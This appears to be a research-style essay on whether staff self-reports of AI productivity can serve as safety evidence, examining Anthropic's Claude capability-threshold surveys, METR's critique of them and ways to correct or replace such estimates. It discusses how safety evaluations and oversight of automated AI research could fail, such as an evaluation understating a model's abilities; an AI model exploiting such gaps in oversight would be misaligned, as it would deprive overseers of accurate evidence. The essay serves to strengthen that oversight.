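In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI, far above the answers in either trial. The reputation of AI tools has also changed, and if people base their answers on it, the increase is little evidence of what the tools do. It is some evidence that the tools have improved if people notice part of the actual effect on their speed.

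Reviews of the field can't settle the question either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports about AI assistants and productivity, and found that perceived effects were more positive than objective ones. This is consistent with a general tendency to overestimate, but the perceived and objective results often come from different studies, with different people, tools and definitions of productivity. A survey in which developers report large gains and an experiment in which other developers show small ones could both be accurate.

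Two trials, almost three years apart and with very different tools, tasks and participants, are too few to establish when people misjudge AI. One of the two gaps may be due to chance. Gathering more evidence would take little work, because a trial that already measures completion times needs only one more question. Researchers would have to ask it in both groups, as Peng and colleagues did, and specify whether they mean a change in time or in speed.

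## What the trials imply for self-reports as safety evidence

Anthropic has asked its staff how much a new Claude model speeds up their work and whether it could replace a researcher. It used the answers as safety evidence, meaning information that helps people decide whether an AI system, or work done with it, is safe enough to proceed. To answer the question about speed, staff have to make the same kind of judgment that METR's developers got wrong.

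### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds beyond which the company requires stronger safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer work.

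Anthropic used to rule this out with automated tests, since a model that fails at short research tasks can hardly do a researcher's whole job. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the limits of those tests, so Anthropic also surveyed its staff. According to the model's system card, the report on its abilities and safety tests published with it, participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research work. Anthropic would consider the threshold not reached if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the participants' median estimate of its productivity boost was below 3×.

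For Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked a broader group a different question. The table converts percentage gains into multiples, so a gain of 100% is 2×.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 16, including people in general research and infrastructure roles |
| Main question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | With three months of better tooling, is it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher? |
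| Answers | None thought it had reached the threshold | Five leaned towards yes at first; Anthropic counted none after talking to them |
| Median productivity estimate | 2× | 2× |
| Mean productivity estimate | 3.2× | 2.5× |
| Weight in the decision | One of several grounds | The main ground |

Of the 16 respondents in the Opus 4.6 survey, 11 considered replacement unlikely, three considered it likely and two thought it was already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It called its case that the model had not reached the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model.

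A mistaken answer would have changed less than this suggests, because Opus 4.6 already had the security protections the threshold requires and Anthropic prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk, in line with the threshold's other requirement. Anthropic had promised such reports for future frontier models partly to avoid depending on subjective judgments of this kind.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey, whose questions Anthropic had shared with METR. One significant problem was that the lowest answer to the main question was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and the result would have looked unanimous.

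METR also criticised the survey's framing. Staff learned from the title and opening that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing, the sample size and the follow-up conversations minor problems.

Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose four of 16 people really think the model could replace a researcher. Two of them misread the question and tick "unlikely", while three others misread it and tick "likely", so five people tick "likely". Talking to those five corrects three mistakes and leaves two believers, but talking to all 16 would reveal four. In Anthropic's case, one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR therefore thought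 it was inaccurate to claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the claim.

With so few people, chance matters too. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff, five positive answers would be compatible with 11% to 59% of all staff answering positively, and zero positive answers would be compatible with up to about 21%.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model rather than on the survey. It also relied on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of research. METR wrote its review under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

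By July 2026, Anthropic was using a different threshold. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

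Anthropic's most important reason for its decision on Opus 5 was that, in day-to-day use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This is still a form of self-report, but Anthropic did not publish a question, sample or count of answers. To assess whether AI was accelerating its work, Anthropic used an index of benchmark results and internal measures that combine productivity estimates with records of usage and output. It publishes little about the internal measures, for competitive reasons. It concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully but had not doubled the pace of progress.

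That conclusion leaves little room for error. Mowshowitz reported a separate METR estimate that AI was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. A modest bias in the productivity estimates could put Anthropic on either side of its own threshold, depending on how much weight the company gives those estimates.

### Do the reports track the effect?

The reasoning behind such surveys has two premises and a conclusion:

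1. People who use an AI tool report that it has a certain effect.
2. Such reports track the effect, meaning that people would report something different if the effect were different.
3. The reports can therefore inform a safety decision that depends on the effect.

The survey must also cover the effect that matters for the decision. METR objected that Anthropic's question about replacing researchers missed part of the danger. AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing researchers if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. Every respondent could then truthfully answer "no" even though the risk Anthropic cares about was already present.

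Tracking is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A clock that is always ten minutes slow still tracks the time, and anyone who knows about the error can correct for it. A single correct reading doesn't show that a clock tracks the time, because a stopped clock is sometimes right too.

Logged durations meet this requirement best, at least when people work on one task at a time. But they can support a claim about speed only when there is something to compare them with.

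The METR developers could forecast which tasks would take longer and, to some extent, where AI would do better. A company's safety team could use these forecasts to choose tasks for closer testing, but not to estimate how much time AI saves overall, because the same developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down.

Developers' ratings of security are much less reliable. In the Stanford experiment, participants with the assistant rated their code as more secure, although it was less secure on most tasks. Most professionals in the Java experiment were confident about programs that were not fully secure. Even in the Gemini study, where ratings and security scores rose together, a high rating was not a good reason to trust a program.

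Developers' estimates of the effect seem to stay about the same whatever the actual effect is. The freelancers in the 2022 web-server trial and the METR developers estimated nearly the same gain in speed, but the measured effects differed by a factor of 2.7. With only two trials this could be a coincidence, but it does not support the second premise.

None of these trials directly tested whether a model could replace a person, which is Anthropic's main question. Its judgment rests partly on things staff can observe. Respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey said the model struggled to revise its plans when it received new information and missed consequences of its changes that the tests did not cover. Anthropic also found real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff can notice such failures without estimating a completion time they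 never observed. If the failures are common and important enough, they are good evidence against full replacement.

The other part of the question was what the model could do after three more months of work on its tooling, which nobody had observed. In one task, Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental version of that software. Staff who had used only the standard tools would have had little basis for predicting that difference. METR was especially sceptical of these predictions from people who had spent little time with the model.

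### Newer tools, larger effects and steady biases

Defenders of staff surveys can point out that the trials tested different tools in different settings. METR's developers worked on mature open-source projects with early-2025 tools, and Stanford's students used a model from before ChatGPT. Anthropic's staff build AI systems and use much more capable models all day. They may also know the METR result and adjust their answers for it, as METR suspects its own staff did in its 2026 survey.

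These differences are good reasons not to assume that Anthropic's staff make the same error, but they don't show that the staff judge accurately. Expertise and practice did not prevent the error among the METR developers, who knew their projects better than almost anyone and had recently done similar work both with and without AI. Anyone using a survey in a safety decision needs a positive reason to trust it, such as a test in which similar people's estimates matched measurements.

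People may also notice large effects more easily than small ones. A tool that makes someone eight times as fast should be hard to confuse with one that makes no difference. Some respondents in the Opus 4.6 survey said the model sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day, with some human help. They can tell that this is fast without timing it, provided they judge correctly how long the work would have taken a person.

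The evidence supports this reply less than one might expect. In the web-server trial, people with Copilot finished in less than half the time, yet their estimates of the gain were no higher than those of people who had only watched a video about Copilot. METR, by contrast, was confident that two people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value had overstated them.

People can also be right about a large effect on one task and wrong about their work as a whole. A developer might correctly report that an AI agent cut a 20-hour job to two hours. If AI did not change her other 80 hours of work that month, her total fell from 100 hours to 82, so she was only 1.22 times as fast overall.

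Even a biased survey could show whether a model is more useful than the last one if the bias stays the same. Suppose people always report 1.5 times the true speedup. Reports of 1.8× one year and 3.6× the next would then correspond to true speedups of 1.2× and 2.4×. Both double, so the survey gets the trend right. But each year's estimate would still be too high, which matters if the threshold is a fixed number such as 2×.

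Anthropic's surveys illustrate how hard it is to keep a bias constant. The mean productivity estimate fell from 3.2× for Opus 4.5 to 2.5× for Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the later estimates as more modest than those from surveys that had focused on heavy users, and does not take the drop as a sign that the newer model helped less. In another survey, Anthropic staff reported an average productivity boost of 50%, or 1.5×. These figures may differ because the respondents, the questions or the models differed, and the averages alone don't show which.

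Of the people who could be surveyed, heavy users know the model best, but they may use it heavily because their work is unusually easy to automate. People with more typical work may not have used the model enough to judge it. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and would like to survey more staff. Asking the same people about every model would make the trend easier to read, although their expectations would still change with AI's reputation.

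METR asked technical workers, in a single questionnaire, to estimate AI's effect on the value of their work at three dates. The median respondent put it at 1.3× in March 2025 and 2× in March 2026, and expected 2.5× in March 2027. These figures describe how respondents thought the effect had changed and would change, so someone who remembers 2025 wrongly will report a smooth but false trend. METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another, which rules out some careless responses but not a shared mistaken belief.

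### When an error is dangerous

If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI as METR's developers did, their survey answers probably make a capability threshold look closer than it is, and the company may introduce safeguards earlier than necessary. The staff's judgment that a model can't replace a researcher would also be more convincing, because they would tend to overrate the model.

This reassurance depends on the direction of the error. The freelancers in the web-server trial apparently underestimated a tool that helped them a lot. If people generally give moderate answers, they will overstate small effects and understate large ones, and safety thresholds concern large effects. If Anthropic's staff understated a model's effect in the same proportion as those freelancers, their median estimate would not reach the company's 3× limit until the true speedup was about 5×.

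An overstated speedup can also lead to too little safety testing. Suppose a developer cuts safety testing from four weeks to two because its testers report that AI makes them twice as fast. If the true figure is 1.34×, the same tests take about three weeks. The testers will have done only two-thirds of them by the release date, unless they notice the problem or drop some tests.

Overconfidence in the security of code is more directly dangerous, because people decide what to check based on how confident they are. The next table uses invented figures for a company where a specialist reviews a change only if its author doubts that it is secure.

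| For every 100 changes | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a security flaw | 20 | 30 |
| Flawed changes whose author has doubts | 10 | 6 |
| Flawed changes that skip the review | 10 | 24 |

The assistant increases the number of flawed changes by half and more than doubles the number of flawed changes that skip the review. A manager who looked only at how often developers had doubts could conclude that security had improved. Asking developers to be honest would not help, because they already report their doubts honestly.

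Engineers' misplaced confidence in their own code review could also affect tests of whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company didn't think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand". If an engineer misses a mistake in such a change, the evaluation may understate the model's abilities. If she then sincerely reported that she had checked the code carefully, the faulty result would look more reliable.

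A safety team should therefore consider whether a false self-report would make it more or less cautious. It can reasonably act on reports of a dangerous capability before they are confirmed, since a false alarm usually costs time and money. Reports that code is secure, that a review was thorough or that a model is still harmless need independent evidence, because acting on a false one removes a safeguard.

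### Correcting a claimed speedup

One might try to keep using productivity estimates by correcting them for the METR perception gap. The developers in that trial believed that AI had multiplied their completion time by 0.80, but the trial measured a multiple of 1.19. The correction factor is the ratio of the two:

1.19 ÷ 0.80 = 1.49

A claimed 2× speedup means that work takes half as long. Multiplying 0.50 by the correction factor of 1.49 gives 0.745, so the corrected speedup is 1 ÷ 0.745, or about 1.34×.

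The same calculation is possible for the web-server trial. Its participants believed they had worked 1.35 times as fast, but the measured figure was 2.26, so their claims need a correction in the opposite direction. The table shows the results of applying both corrections to figures from Anthropic's surveys.

| Claimed speed | Where the figure comes from | Corrected as in the METR trial | Corrected as in the web-server trial |
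|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Lowest answer for Opus 4.6 | 0.87× | 2.2× |
| 2× | Median for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 1.34× | 3.3× |
| 3× | Limit in the Opus 4.5 survey | 2.0× | 5.0× |
| 8× | Highest answer for Opus 4.6 | 5.4× | 13× |

The two corrections differ so much that neither is usable. One turns the median claim into a modest gain, while the other puts it above the limit Anthropic set for Opus 4.5. Being more recent or better known doesn't make the METR trial's factor a better fit for Anthropic's staff, since the factor came from 16 people who used different tools on different work.

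The factor is also imprecise even for the trial it comes from. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which gives factors between about 1.28 and 1.74. Dividing a claimed 2× by these factors gives anything from 1.15× to 1.57×, before accounting for uncertainty in what the developers believed.

The trial also can't show whether the error is a multiple or a fixed number of percentage points, because it provides only one average belief and one average effect. If the error is fixed, subtracting the METR developers' 39 points from a claimed 50% saving leaves 11%, or a speedup of 1.12×. If people are repeating what they have heard about AI, both calculations are meaningless, because the claim contains no information about the effect.

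It is also unclear whether "productivity" in Anthropic's surveys means completion time. An engineer may count the extra tools she builds with AI as a gain, even though she would never have built them by hand. The METR correction is for estimates of how long a fixed set of tasks took. Applying it to her answer could therefore adjust for an error she didn't make, while leaving her actual error uncorrected.

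The same ambiguity affects claims about later models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a 4× productivity uplift mentioned in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one reading, the model is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work for each hour they work now. If that were true, the post's author would expect very powerful AI much sooner. But it is unclear whether Anthropic meant this, or how far the 4× figure reflects the company's own view.

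Anthropic's newer threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, which also differs from how fast individuals work. Suppose engineering takes up 60% of the time in a research project, and AI doesn't speed up the other 40%. To double the pace of the whole project, AI would have to make the engineering six times as fast. If engineering took up only half the time, no speedup in engineering could double the pace. Anthropic reports that the acceleration it observed was mainly in engineering rather than in research judgment, so even if its engineers accurately reported a 2× speedup, progress would not necessarily have doubled.

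### Better evidence and what it costs

METR (2026) warns that developers' estimates of their own speedups "can be quite unreliable", but hopes that well-chosen questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, can still produce useful information. Anthropic likewise argues that measuring a model's effect on real research may eventually be cheaper and more accurate than building ever harder test tasks. This is a sensible aim now that models pass most of the old tests, but what staff report still needs to be checked.

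Task logs are the easiest addition. Staff would record when they start and stop work on a task, which tools they used and whether they finished it. This takes perhaps a minute per task and gives the company recorded durations instead of impressions. Logs become unreliable when someone supervises several agents at once, so staff would also have to record how long they worked on each task themselves and when the result was ready. Many people dislike keeping such records, and those who skip them may be the busiest.

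To learn what AI changed, the company also needs some tasks done without it. It could randomly choose 10% of logged tasks to be done without AI and let staff use AI on the rest. If times varied as much as in the METR trial, about 210 tasks, 21 of them without AI, would give an 80% chance of detecting that a claimed 2× speedup was really 1.34×. If a typical task takes one hour with AI and two without, the experiment would add about 21 hours of work in total.

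Detecting smaller differences takes far more tasks. Distinguishing a true speedup of 1.8× from 2× would take about 3,000 tasks, with 300 of them done by hand. These calculations also assume that tasks are independent and that staff don't withhold the ones they most want to do with AI. Some developers in METR's second trial did withhold such tasks. An employer could make this harder by drawing tasks from an existing work queue instead of asking people to volunteer them. The employer would still have to persuade staff to do tedious work by hand, and some tasks may no longer be feasible without AI.

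A company can use screen recordings to check the logs and see where the time went. This probably takes a lot of work, since people in METR's trial had to label the videos in small steps and the researchers then excluded many of them. Recording also intrudes on employees' privacy, may capture confidential work and can change how people behave. A company could record a small random sample of tasks, which would be enough to find out whether the logs are roughly right but not to study rare failures.

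To assess security, someone other than the author has to examine the code, ideally without knowing whether AI helped write it, though reviewers may recognise an AI's style. The New York University researchers needed more than one person-hour for each short program, and large agent-written changes would take longer. A company can reduce this work by grading a random sample, but the sample must include code that its developers feel sure about, because that is where misplaced confidence does the most harm.

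With little effort, a developer can publish a survey's exact wording and answer options, how many people it invited, how many declined and how long the respondents had used the model. Anthropic described its main question in the Opus 4.6 card, but METR learned of the answer scale and the leading introduction only because Anthropic shared the questions. Neither the Opus 4.5 nor the Opus 4.6 survey description gives the number of people who declined. That number matters because enthusiasts may be more willing than others to spend two hours testing a new model.

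METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording and let respondents give any percentage or at least choose "Very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. These changes would show more clearly what staff believe but wouldn't make those beliefs more accurate, since asking 160 people instead of 16 reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. METR therefore also suggested tracking quantities that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of its research.
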